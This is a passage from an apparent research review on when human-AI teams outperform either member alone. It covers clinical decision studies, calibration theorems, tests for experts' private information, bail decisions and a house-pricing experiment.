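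In Scenario 3 the doctors use the same weights, but the two members' strengths differ more. The relative weaknesses are −0.70 and +0.70, and the covariance is 0.175. The team now beats the algorithm, with a loss of 0.45 against 0.50. In Scenario 1 the doctors trust each member where it is the worse of the two. The covariance is −0.16, and the team does worse than either member alone.

The weights in Scenarios 2 and 3 represent a doctor who picks the better member 75% of the time. Whether that is enough for the team to beat both members depends on the task. In Scenario 2, a wrong pick on type 1 loses 0.65 grades, while a right pick on type 2 gains only 0.15, so the doctor would have to pick correctly more than 81% of the time. In Scenario 3, the loss is 0.95 and the gain is 0.45, so 68% is enough. The same skill at judging when to trust the algorithm therefore makes the team complementary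 in Scenario 3 but not in Scenario 2.

For two case types, Donahue and colleagues also give a shortcut, a minimum size for the relative weakness on type 1. When the types are equally common, the minimum is (H − A)(w₁ + w₂) / |w₂ − w₁|. It equals 0.5 in Scenarios 2 and 3, so the relative weakness is too small in Scenario 2 (0.40) and large enough in Scenario 3 (0.70). The shortcut works only if the human also gets the larger weight on the type where the human is better, a requirement found in the proof. The inequality alone doesn't ensure this, because the absolute value ignores which weight is larger. Scenario 1 therefore meets the minimum, with 0.40 against about 0.31, although its team is the worst of all.

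A team can beat both members even when both find the same cases difficult, if those cases are much harder for one member than for the other. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the doctor's losses are 1.48 and 0.02 and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47, so both do worse on type 1, which might be the blurred images. The relative weaknesses are again −0.70 and +0.70, and with the same weights the team again reaches 0.45. Whether the members' individual errors are correlated matters more when the human doesn't know how good the AI is, a problem Byun and Wilder (2026) study in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*.

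The model suggests that designers should want members with uneven, contrasting strengths. Donahue and colleagues mention retraining the algorithm, or assigning several people to the cases where human judgement is most needed. They also warn that very uneven losses may be hard to achieve, and may be unfair when case types coincide with groups of people. The comparison of Scenarios 2 and 3 also holds both average losses fixed. In practice, an algorithm retrained to specialise may get worse on one case type by more than it improves on the other, and the higher average loss could cancel the gain.

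### Why confidence is a poor guide to the better member

A team needs some signal that indicates which member to follow. It could use stated confidence, for example by following a doctor who is 95% sure over an algorithm that is 60% sure. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule based on stated confidence guarantees that the team will beat both members, even when each member's confidence matches how often that member is right.

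They consider yes-or-no questions on which every member states a *calibrated* probability. Calibrated probabilities match frequencies, so that of all the patients to whom a doctor gives a 70% chance of being ill, 70% are ill. A fixed rule then turns the probabilities into a single answer. It might average them and round, or adopt the answer of the most confident member. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate member, whatever the population of cases. That is a much lower bar than complementarity. They prove that every reliable rule follows the same member all the time, except possibly when another member is completely certain. (When the favoured member is at exactly 50%, the rule may give either answer, as long as it always gives the same one.)

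The construction in their proof gives a small example when applied to averaging. A ward has 12 patients, of whom 9 are ill. The doctor is certain that 2 are ill but can't distinguish the other 7 ill patients from the 3 healthy ones, so the doctor gives each of those 10 a 70% probability of being ill. The algorithm identifies those 7 with certainty but can't distinguish the other 2 ill patients from the healthy ones, so it assigns each of those 5 a probability of 40%.

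| Patients | True condition | Doctor | Algorithm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 7 | ill | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The doctor and the algorithm are both calibrated. Their average is above 50% for every patient, so the averaging rule declares everyone ill and is correct for 9 of the 12. The doctor alone would also be correct for 9, and the algorithm alone for 10. In a second ward of 12, the doctor and the algorithm swap roles. Over both wards, each member alone is correct for 19 of 24 patients (79%) and the averaging rule for 18 (75%), so averaging two calibrated opinions is less accurate here than using either one alone.

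The general proof works the same way. If a rule doesn't always follow the same member, it contradicts each member at some combination of probabilities. For each member, Peng and colleagues build a population in which that combination comes up only in cases where the rule is wrong. In that population, the rule is less accurate than the member it contradicts and no more accurate than any other member. They then mix these populations in equal parts, which makes the rule less accurate than every member.

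Decisions go wrong in the two wards because each member's probability is correct on its own but not in combination with the other's. In the first ward, 70% of the patients whom the doctor puts at 70% are ill, but none of these patients are ill when the algorithm puts them at 40%. This can't be seen from either probability alone, but a hospital that recorded past pairs of probabilities would soon notice it, and in this artificial example it could diagnose all 24 patients correctly.

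Complete certainty is an exception because nothing another member adds can change it. If a calibrated doctor gives a probability of 100%, the patient is ill, whatever the algorithm's output. A probability of 95% isn't enough, since the remaining 5% could be exactly the cases in which the algorithm disagrees. Peng and colleagues see this as a workable division of labour, in which one member makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Meehl's broken leg is a good example. However, the guarantee requires that doctors are never wrong when they are certain, and real doctors sometimes are.

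The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that averaging or voting usually fails. The two wards were constructed to defeat a particular rule, and a hospital's real patients may be nothing like the ones in them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues used a formula to combine doctors' and language models' lists of diagnoses, and the result beat both. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because one success doesn't show that a formula would succeed everywhere. The theorem also assumes that nothing is known about how the members' errors relate, and Peng and colleagues point to two kinds of knowledge that would help. The first is that the members err independently, in which case a majority vote can be more accurate than any one voter (Condorcet's jury theorem). Independence is hard to ensure when a human and an algorithm look at the same case, so it is more practical to collect both members'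 predictions together with the outcomes and learn from them whom to follow.

The choice of loss also matters. If the team reports a probability and its loss is the squared distance from the truth, a plain average of the members' probabilities is never worse than the worse member, because the squared error of an average can't exceed the average of the squared errors. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens under other losses, for questions with more than two answers, and when the population of cases is realistically restricted.

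*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which a separate program assigns each case to the human or the model. It proves that the program must be able to identify the cases on which each is better. The program cannot do this when the human relies on information that the program cannot observe. The paper also notes that a program that fully understood every member could make the predictions itself, so no team would be needed.

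### Counting right and wrong answers

Records of past decisions can at least show whether a team relied on the right member. Campagner and colleagues sort each decision into one of eight patterns, according to whether the human's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). The table gives the counts for each pattern in two of the seven clinical studies they analyse: the knee-scan study described earlier and one in which orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays.

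| Pattern | Human first, AI, final decision | Knee MRI | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong, wrong, wrong | 82 | 4 |
| 001 | wrong, wrong, right | 1 | 10 |
| 010 | wrong, right, wrong | 238 | 9 |
| 011 | wrong, right, right | 46 | 38 |
| 100 | right, wrong, wrong | 21 | 5 |
| 101 | right, wrong, right | 202 | 45 |
| 110 | right, right, wrong | 11 | 16 |
| 111 | right, right, right | 947 | 161 |

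*Human correction* holds when 101 is more common than 010, meaning that the human is right more often than wrong when the final decision sides with the human against the AI. *Algorithmic correction* holds when 011 is more common than 100, which is the same requirement for decisions that side with the AI. If the final decision never departs from an answer that the human and AI share, the team achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is also more accurate than the human, human correction alone is necessary and sufficient, because a team that beats the AI then also beats the human.

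This is the simplest form of Donahue and colleagues' formula, in which yes-or-no decisions fall into four types according to which members are right, and every loss is 0 or 1. The members' losses differ only when exactly one of them is right. In those cases, listening to the human adds an error when only the AI is right (pattern 010) and avoids one when only the human is right (pattern 101). The team's loss is therefore lower than the AI's (T − A is negative) exactly when human correction holds.

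In practice, people do sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares. Campagner and colleagues' Theorem 4 allows for this. A team is complementary if and only if, in counts or probabilities,

(101) − (010) > (110) − (001) and (011) − (100) > (110) − (001).

The right side is a penalty for departing from a shared answer, and it is positive when people spoil more shared right answers than they repair shared wrong ones. For the X-rays, the left sides are 45 − 9 = 36 and 38 − 5 = 33, and the penalty is 16 − 10 = 6, so both conditions hold. Subtracting the penalty shows that the team gave 30 more right answers than the AI alone and 27 more than the orthopaedists alone. For the knee scans, the first condition fails because the left side is 202 − 238 = −36 and the penalty is 10. The difference of 46 is the number of extra errors calculated earlier. The second condition holds, with a left side of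 25 and the same penalty.

Theorem 4 is a rearrangement of the definition. Adding up the patterns in which the final decision was right and subtracting those in which the AI was right gives the first inequality. Subtracting those in which the human was right instead gives the second. No dataset could therefore contradict the theorem, so its agreement with the seven studies isn't evidence for it. Like the definition, it can be applied only once the outcomes are known, but a hospital with a disappointing team can use it to find out which kind of mistake is responsible.

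The counts also show why a common standard for *appropriate reliance* is a poor substitute for complementarity. Campagner and colleagues define it as accepting right advice more often than rejecting it (011 above 010) and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it (101 above 100). Suppose the AI is right in 100 disagreements and the human switches in 60 of them, while the human is right in another 30 and holds firm in 20. This team meets both requirements, but the human's refusals to switch added 40 errors and avoided only 20, so the AI would have done better alone.

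### The "dominance trap"

Three of the seven clinical studies showed complementarity. The next table gives each party's accuracy. It also shows how often clinicians kept their first answer when the AI disagreed with them, calculated from Campagner and colleagues' counts.

| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Kept own answer when it was right | Kept own answer when it was wrong | Complementary? |
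|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% | no |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% | no |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% | no |
| Endoscopy: bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% | no |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% | yes |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% | yes |
| Endoscopy: colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% | yes |

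The last two percentage columns show the weight on the human in the two types of case where the human and the AI disagree. Complementarity is impossible when these weights are equal, and the knee radiologists' weights were close, at 0.91 and 0.84. They kept their first reading almost regardless of whether it was right. The orthopaedists changed only a tenth of their right answers but four fifths of their wrong ones.

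The humans were slightly more accurate than the AI in all three successes and less accurate in all four failures. Algorithmic correction held in every study, but human correction held only in the three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that users can come to rely too much on a strong AI, so that they stop looking for its mistakes and no longer provide the corrections the team needs.

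Their counts give little support to the explanation that clinicians had become too deferential, which should have led them to give up many right answers to the AI. In the four failures, clinicians kept their right answers in 85% to 91% of disagreements, at least as often as in two of the three successes. These teams failed because of under-reliance on the AI, as in the knee study. In the other three failures, clinicians kept a wrong answer against the AI's right one far more often than they gave up a right answer for its wrong one: 102 times versus 12 for the heart traces, 649 versus 75 for bleeding and 350 versus 61 for bowel lesions.

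Much of the pattern depends on how often each party is right when they disagree. When the AI is much more accurate than the clinicians, it is right in most disagreements, so clinicians have more chances to keep a wrong answer than a right one. The clinicians who assessed bleeding kept more of their right answers and fewer of their wrong ones than those who assessed colitis. Their team still did not outperform both of its members, because the AI alone was right in 1,025 disagreements and the clinicians alone in only 485. In the colitis study, the clinicians alone were right in 635 disagreements and the AI alone in 519. These results illustrate the left side of Donahue and colleagues' condition, where a larger gap in average loss requires more selective weights. To beat the AI on the knee scans, the radiologists would have had to accept its answer in at least 93 of the 284 cases in which only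 the AI was right, about twice as often as they did.

These comparisons involve different tasks and clinicians, so they can't show what would happen if the same people worked with a stronger AI. In all seven studies, the clinicians also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may make people stick to their first judgement. Deference could be a larger problem where the AI's answer comes first. The evidence is also narrower than seven studies would suggest, because three are parts of one large endoscopy experiment and five used a simulated AI. The X-ray study, which had by far the largest gain, is hard to interpret because its counts add up to 288 decisions, while 7 orthopaedists reading 12 images once each would produce 84.

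## What can people know that a model cannot see, and how can this be tested?

People who examine a patient or listen to a caller often learn facts that a model's inputs leave out. Researchers can test for such knowledge without knowing what the facts are, by finding cases that are identical in the data but that an expert treated differently, and checking whether the expert's choices match what happened later. One such test found that emergency physicians' decisions contained information missing from the data, even though a simple score could be more accurate than the physicians. In studies of bail judges, however, much of what judges pick up outside the case file seems to make their decisions worse.

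### Why facts are missing from the data

Some facts are available only to the person who is present. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a child-abuse hotline, where a call worker has to decide whether the agency should investigate a report. The risk model uses administrative records about the child and the family, but only the worker hears what the caller says.

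Other facts are easy to record but still missing from the model's data. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula for judging how dangerous a patient's gut bleeding is, does not include them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that the patient's electronic record may not mention the drug either, especially if the patient has rarely seen a doctor. An emergency physician can ask the patient about it.

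Hundreds of researchers tried to predict children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey answers and test results collected by age 9. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction, the best model scored 0.19. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families at home to look for facts missing from the data. They deliberately included many families for whom the best model's predictions had been far off.

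Lola had a grade average of 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. When she was young and her mother was in trouble, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, which the survey did not cover. Hennessey had 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. She had said she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, but the answer could not show that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes called the police. Charles had 1.75 instead of 3.15 because he attended online school from the basement and played video games during the term that counted. A social worker who knew these families when the children were 9 might have known about the neighbour and the fights, but nobody could have known then that Charles would attend school from the basement.

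Cost and policy also keep facts out of a model's data. Survey designers drop questions to stay within budget, and an organisation may exclude a fact because using it is illegal or seems unfair. Georgia State University leaves race and ethnicity out of its early-warning systems for struggling students, as Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) note in *Discretion in the Loop*.

A model can even have a fact among its inputs and learn nothing from it, because the fact is too rare. In Lundberg and colleagues' study, one boy's landlord built a gym in the basement because the boy loved fitness. A survey question about this would get only one "yes". Combinations of facts are rarer still. If all 12,942 features were yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived, and the researchers had only 2,121 children to learn from.

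Lundberg and colleagues split a model's average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Y is the outcome, X the recorded data and f(X) the model's prediction. The term E[Var(Y | X)] measures how much outcomes differ among people whose data are identical. This is the *irreducible error*, which no model restricted to those data can lower. The last term, *learning error*, measures how far the prediction is from the average outcome of people with the same data. Private information about the neighbour or the blood thinners can reduce the irreducible error. People without private information can still reduce the learning error if they predict outcomes for a rare combination of recorded facts more accurately than the model does.

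### Outcomes that nobody observes

Private information also distorts the data that models learn from. A child welfare agency only finds out what an investigation would reveal if a call worker decides to investigate, and a court only finds out whether a defendant will return for trial if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, where a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model trains on.

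Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Fifty of them have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back, and 10% of these would miss their court date, compared with half of the other 50. The judge notices the relatives and releases all 50 defendants who have one, plus 10 of the others. Ten of the 60 released defendants fail to appear, so a model trained on the results estimates a 17% risk for everyone with this record. If the court trusted the model and released all 100, 30 would fail to appear. The model's estimate looked accurate only because the judge had chosen whom to release using information the model lacked.

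Checking the model against past outcomes would not expose the mistake, since those outcomes come from the same 60 people. Holstein and colleagues note that the usual statistical corrections assume that humans had no information beyond the model's inputs, and that assumption fails here. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data that the old one produced. More capable models do not remove this difficulty, because the missing outcomes never occurred.

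Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistent human decisions can help a model learn, because they let through some cases that a consistent decider would have rejected, and the model can learn from how those cases turn out. If past choices are too consistent, a model trained on them will preserve their biases. Differences between deciders can also provide this kind of evidence. When a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the outcomes of the extra people whom lenient judges release give some indication of what would happen if strict judges released more.

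### Less accurate, but better informed

Since recorded outcomes are incomplete even at their best, it is tempting to settle for comparing accuracy and to conclude that an expert who does worse than the algorithm has nothing to add. Alur and colleagues show why this is a mistake. Their example is an outcome made up of a recorded part, an unrecorded part and noise:

Y = X + U + noise.

The algorithm has only X, so its best forecast is X. The expert knows both X and U but uses them crudely, noting only whether each is positive or negative:

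expert's forecast = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise,

where the sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. With invented numbers and no noise, Y could be the length of a hospital stay, in days above or below the average. X is what the medical record implies, and U is the effect of the patient's situation at home. The four kinds of patient are equally common.

| Record (X) | Home (U) | Actual stay (Y) | Algorithm | Doctor |
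|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +1 | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| +4 | −1 | +3 | +4 | 0 |
| −4 | +1 | −3 | −4 | 0 |
| −4 | −1 | −5 | −4 | −2 |

The algorithm is always off by one day and the doctor by three. The doctor's forecasts are too close to zero, but even multiplying them by the best constant, 2.5, leaves an average squared error of 4.5, compared with 1 for the algorithm. Yet a program that had both the record and the doctor's forecast could predict every stay exactly. When the record implies +4, a forecast of +2 from the doctor means the stay will be +5, and a forecast of 0 means it will be +3.

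Suppose another doctor ignores the patients' homes and forecasts +1 or −1 from the record alone. This doctor is also off by three days on average, but these forecasts would not improve the program's predictions. The two doctors have the same average error, even though only the first has information that the program lacks.

### Swapping decisions between look-alike patients

Alur and colleagues' *ExpertTest* distinguishes these two doctors. It starts from the assumption that the expert has no extra information, so that once the recorded data are known, the expert's decision reveals nothing more about the outcome. The procedure then checks how well this assumption fits the data:

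1. Choose pairs of cases whose recorded data are as close to identical as possible, using each case only once.
2. Calculate the expert's total loss on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions, so that each case gets the decision meant for the other. Calculate the loss again, and repeat the whole exercise many times from the original data.
4. Count how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones, breaking ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value, the probability that an expert with no extra information would do this well by luck.

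Swapping an expert's predictions for two patients with identical records should help as often as it hurts if the expert was only guessing between them, but it will usually make the predictions less accurate if the expert knew which patient was sicker. A positive result applies to every algorithm limited to the same inputs, because none can tell identical records apart. Imperfect matches weaken the test, since a small recorded difference might explain the expert's choice. Adding pairs makes the test more sensitive but usually requires accepting worse matches.

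Alur and colleagues applied the test to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these adverse outcomes.

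The Glasgow-Blatchford score combines nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. The table compares the physicians with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes: share admitted | No adverse outcome: share sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
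| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

At its most accurate threshold, the score is right 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the physicians. But using that threshold would have sent home roughly 410 of the 1,500 or so patients with adverse outcomes, whereas the physicians sent home about 15. The physicians had accepted many unnecessary admissions to avoid dangerous discharges. When the threshold is set so that the score also admits 99% of patients with adverse outcomes, the physicians are slightly more accurate.

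The researchers formed 500 pairs of patients identical on all nine inputs. In most pairs, swapping the decisions changed nothing, because the physicians had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. In 21 pairs, a swap raised the loss, because the physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and discharged the one who didn't. In 2 pairs they had done the reverse, so a swap lowered the loss.

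If the physicians had no extra information, each of these 23 pairs would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of 21 or more heads in 23 tosses is about 1 in 30,000. Alur and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, the smallest that their 1,000 reshuffles could produce. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so that split could easily be due to chance.

The result holds however much worse a dangerous discharge is than an unnecessary admission, because swapping the decisions in any of the 21 pairs would turn two correct decisions into one of each error. The test therefore avoids the problem that makes the comparison of 55% with 79% hard to interpret.

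A positive result shows that the physicians had extra information, but not what it was, how useful it was or how to combine it with the score. The information is extra only relative to the score's nine inputs, so a model with access to the full medical record might already have some of it. A negative result in a small sample would be only weak evidence that the physicians had no extra information, as the 100 pairs show.

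The test also assumes that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome, but admitting a patient to hospital might. After admission, a specialist may treat a bleed that would have stopped by itself at home, which makes the admission look correct. Alur and colleagues reply that a different doctor usually decides on treatment and that their data include readmissions. This reduces the problem, but some of the 21 pairs could still have arisen this way.

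### Cases that no available model can tell apart

Identical records are hard to find. When the same research group divided 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the nine inputs, it got 669 groups, most with just a handful of patients. No two X-rays are identical. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) therefore replaces identical cases with cases that cannot be told apart by any model in a chosen class, such as all the models a hospital could realistically use.

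They call a set of cases S *indistinguishable* for a class of models if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. Within such a set, a higher prediction from any of the models says almost nothing about whether the outcome is more likely. A program sorts all cases into sets like this, and a simple regression in each set then predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. Alur and colleagues prove that this beats every model in the class by at least 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² in squared error, give or take 2α, where Ŷ is the expert's judgement and the covariance is taken within the set.

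Suppose that half of the patients in a set are ill and no model can tell which half. A model can do no better than give everyone a 50% risk, which has an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor calls half of them ill and is correct for 70% of the patients in each half. Giving a 70% risk to the patients the doctor calls ill and 30% to the others reduces the error to 0.21. The covariance is 0.1, so the formula gives the same reduction of 0.04. If the doctor were only guessing, the covariance would be zero and the regression would give the doctor's calls no weight.

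Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading models and three radiologists checked for collapsed lungs. Across all patients, the radiologists were no better than the models. But for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, all eight models predicted a collapsed lung, so they cleared none of the healthy patients in this group. The three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of those healthy patients.

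The radiologists also missed some patients who were ill. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The models were therefore right about 106 patients, and the three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. Letting a radiologist overrule the models here would hardly have reduced errors, and in one case would have increased them. The radiologists' opinions were still useful for judging risk. Of the patients the first radiologist called ill, 79% had a collapsed lung, compared with 49% of those the same radiologist called healthy. A hospital could use that difference to decide who needs another scan.

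The radiologists in this experiment saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information and contributed by reading the same image differently from the model. A majority vote of five other radiologists determined the correct answers, which may have favoured the human readers if radiologists tend to share habits.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the bleeding patients again. For the class of models, the researchers chose small decision trees, which sort patients with up to three successive questions about their data. This produced 7 sets of patients instead of 669, and the physicians' decisions remained informative within them. But when the researchers added those decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients, the squared error fell only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance.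 The physicians did have extra information, but it may have been too little to improve the average prediction much.

What physicians know that the model cannot see could matter more in selected cases. One rule left a single set of patients to the physicians and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 54% of the patients who didn't need admission, while the physicians admitted 77%. However, it caught 97.4% of adverse outcomes, below the guidelines' minimum of 99%. The researchers compared 2,187 possible rules on the same 724 patients, so the results for any rule that stands out are probably somewhat better than they would be on new patients.

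### Advisers who change what happens

The whole purpose of an expert's decision is often to change the outcome. Schechtman and colleagues studied advisers at Georgia State University who used software that flagged at-risk students. In a randomised trial, students with these advisers had a 7% higher six-year graduation rate than students with standard advising. The trial tested the advisers, the software and the advising procedure as one package, so it can't show how much the advisers' own knowledge contributed.

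Schechtman and colleagues call an adviser's action *expertly targeted* if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm didn't know, and that information is part of why it helped. One adviser learned that a student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, and planned a timetable with classrooms close together. The student got high grades that term. Giving the same timetable to everyone would not count, even if it helped them all.

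They prove that records of students' data, advisers' actions and later outcomes can never establish all three requirements. Suppose that students who receive timetable advice are more likely to enrol again than other students with the same data. The records could be exactly the same whether the advice helped them or students who already planned to return were the ones who asked for it.

Schechtman and colleagues ran a version of ExpertTest to look for advisers' actions that might be expertly targeted. Using data from 3,507 meetings with 424 students, they swapped the advisers' actions between similar students. Of 20 types of action, 5 predicted grades or re-enrolment in ways that the students' data did not explain. These 5 types made up 67% of the advisers' actions, and the researchers call that share potentially expertly targeted.

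The 67% is better read as an upper limit for these five types of action. For example, it includes every timetable recommendation, although the test can't show that each one drew on special knowledge. A more serious problem is that the test used student data only from the time of enrolment and the current semester. An adviser who looked up last term's grades would therefore seem to have private information, even though a model could easily have used those grades too.

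The advisers' notes give better evidence, but it is mixed. Three of the five actions predicted worse results, apparently because advisers had directed them at students in trouble. Of the 166 reasons advisers gave for asking a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, such as missed appointments, which software could easily record. Other reasons would be much harder to anticipate. One student was in college mainly because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go, and the adviser looked for classes that might inspire the student. Schechtman and colleagues found many such reasons, each uncommon, so adding a few more fields to the database would not capture them.

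### When private information is mostly noise

Bail judges also see things that no database contains. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government digest of research on New York City, mentions that a defendant's demeanour may sway them. Nervousness might be a sign that the defendant will flee, or only that the defendant has never been in court before.

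The digest is based on *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018). They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released, the only legal basis for these decisions in New York City. Because this outcome is missing for jailed defendants, they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In their simulation, following the model could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by about 40% without increasing crime.

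Kleinberg and colleagues then trained another model to predict what the judges would decide, using only the case data. This "predicted judge" reproduces a judge's usual response to a record and leaves out everything else, including the defendant's demeanour, the judge's mood and any real private information. It did better than the actual judges. They conclude that the judges treated noise as signal and lost more through inconsistency than they gained from private information.

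This is consistent with the emergency-room study because the two methods measure different things. Suppose that perfect use of what a judge notices in court would lower the average squared error by 1, but that mood and irrelevant impressions raise it by 3. Removing the influence of everything outside the file then lowers the error by 2, so the predicted judge is more accurate than the real one. ExpertTest could still detect the useful information, given enough cases. A positive test therefore doesn't justify letting an expert overrule a model freely, and a judge may know something useful even when the predicted judge is more accurate.

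The bail results also depend on what judges are trying to achieve. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) note that a judge's departures from predicted risk may reflect mistakes, different preferences or information missing from the data. In a separate analysis of 758,027 New York decisions, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*). This is a lower bound, so the remaining judges may also make systematic mistakes that the data can't establish.

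Judges may also differ widely in how much they know. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in a US city where judges saw a risk score based on facts such as earlier arrests and probation status. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, which an average over all judges would hide. There were signs that these judges made more use of relevant private information.

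### Models that read notes, look at images and listen to speech

Many of these examples involve models that work with tables of numbers. Models that can also process text, images and audio have access to more information, so some of what only people knew in older studies is now available to models too. In another of Alur, Raghavan and Shah's experiments, participants looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model was right 72% of the time and the best set of participants 67%, but the participants' guesses contained information that the model lacked. The model had only 33 features taken from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. A model given the photograph itself might have picked up the information that the participants used.

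The same applies to the hotline call if the agency records it and the law allows a model to process the recording. It also applies to the advisers' notes. Once an adviser has asked a student and written down that the student can't walk far, a language model can use that information.

A model that talks to people could ask for some of this information itself, starting with easy questions such as whether a patient takes blood thinners. Schechtman and colleagues accept that language models may gather some of the information advisers now collect, but they doubt that students would tell a machine everything, because some sensitive facts may come out only in a relationship of trust. They add that students may not want such facts in a permanent record. Both concerns are plausible, but the advising study didn't compare what students told advisers with what they would have told a chatbot.

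People may also add something when they and the model have the same material. In Zöller and colleagues' 2025 study of written cases, physicians often named the right diagnosis when a language model had missed it, although both worked from the same text. The physicians' advantage came from how they used the text, so a better model could eliminate it without more information.

The studies of bleeding patients, X-rays and students did not test experts against a model that could read all the notes or hold a conversation. Alur and colleagues' method would in principle allow such a test. Researchers would add such models to the class, find the patients whom even these models can't tell apart, and check whether the physicians' judgement still predicts who gets worse. Getting the data would be harder, because the models would need the same chance to question each patient as the physicians had.

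## Do people use their extra information well when a model advises them?

People usually make some use of information that a model lacks, but they rarely get its full value. In one experiment, showing people a photograph that the model couldn't see was enough for teams to outperform both the people alone and the model alone. In a larger experiment, radiologists were no more accurate on average with AI advice than without it, although the AI was better than most of them. Two mistakes account for much of the loss. People tend to give a model's advice the same weight whether or not they know something extra, and they treat the advice as new evidence even when it rests on facts they have already considered.

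### A photograph that only people could see

Hemmer and colleagues measured the accuracy of people alone, an AI alone and the two as a team in an experiment on house prices. The AI predicted a house's asking price from its street, city, size, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Of the 101 online participants in the analysis, 53 saw only these facts and 48 also saw a photograph of the house. Each participant priced 15 houses. They gave their own estimate first, then saw the AI's estimate and adjusted it to produce the joint decision.

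| Average per house | Without photo | With photo |
|---|---|---|
| Error of people alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Error of the AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Error of the team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |

Teams with the photo were clearly more accurate than the AI, while the $3,000 advantage of teams without the photo could be due to chance. The inherent potential, which is the gain from using the person's estimate whenever it was closer than the AI's, was $19,000 higher with the photo. People with the photo also realised more of that potential, 45% compared with 34%. But they lost almost half of the resulting gain by moving other estimates further from the right price.

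The photo made people working alone about $51,000 more accurate, but it made the teams only $12,000 more accurate. A large house on an expensive street often looks expensive, so the photo partly repeats what the AI has already inferred from the size and address. The smaller gain therefore doesn't mean that people wasted three quarters of the photo's value.

### An AI that makes different mistakes

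In Hemmer and colleagues' other experiment, people and the AI saw the same pictures, so neither had extra information. The researchers instead varied how much the AI's mistakes differed from people's. They asked 144 participants to sort 15 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car or airplane, first alone and then with the AI's answer. One group had an ordinary AI, and the other had a specialised AI that the researchers had trained to do well on images people find difficult.

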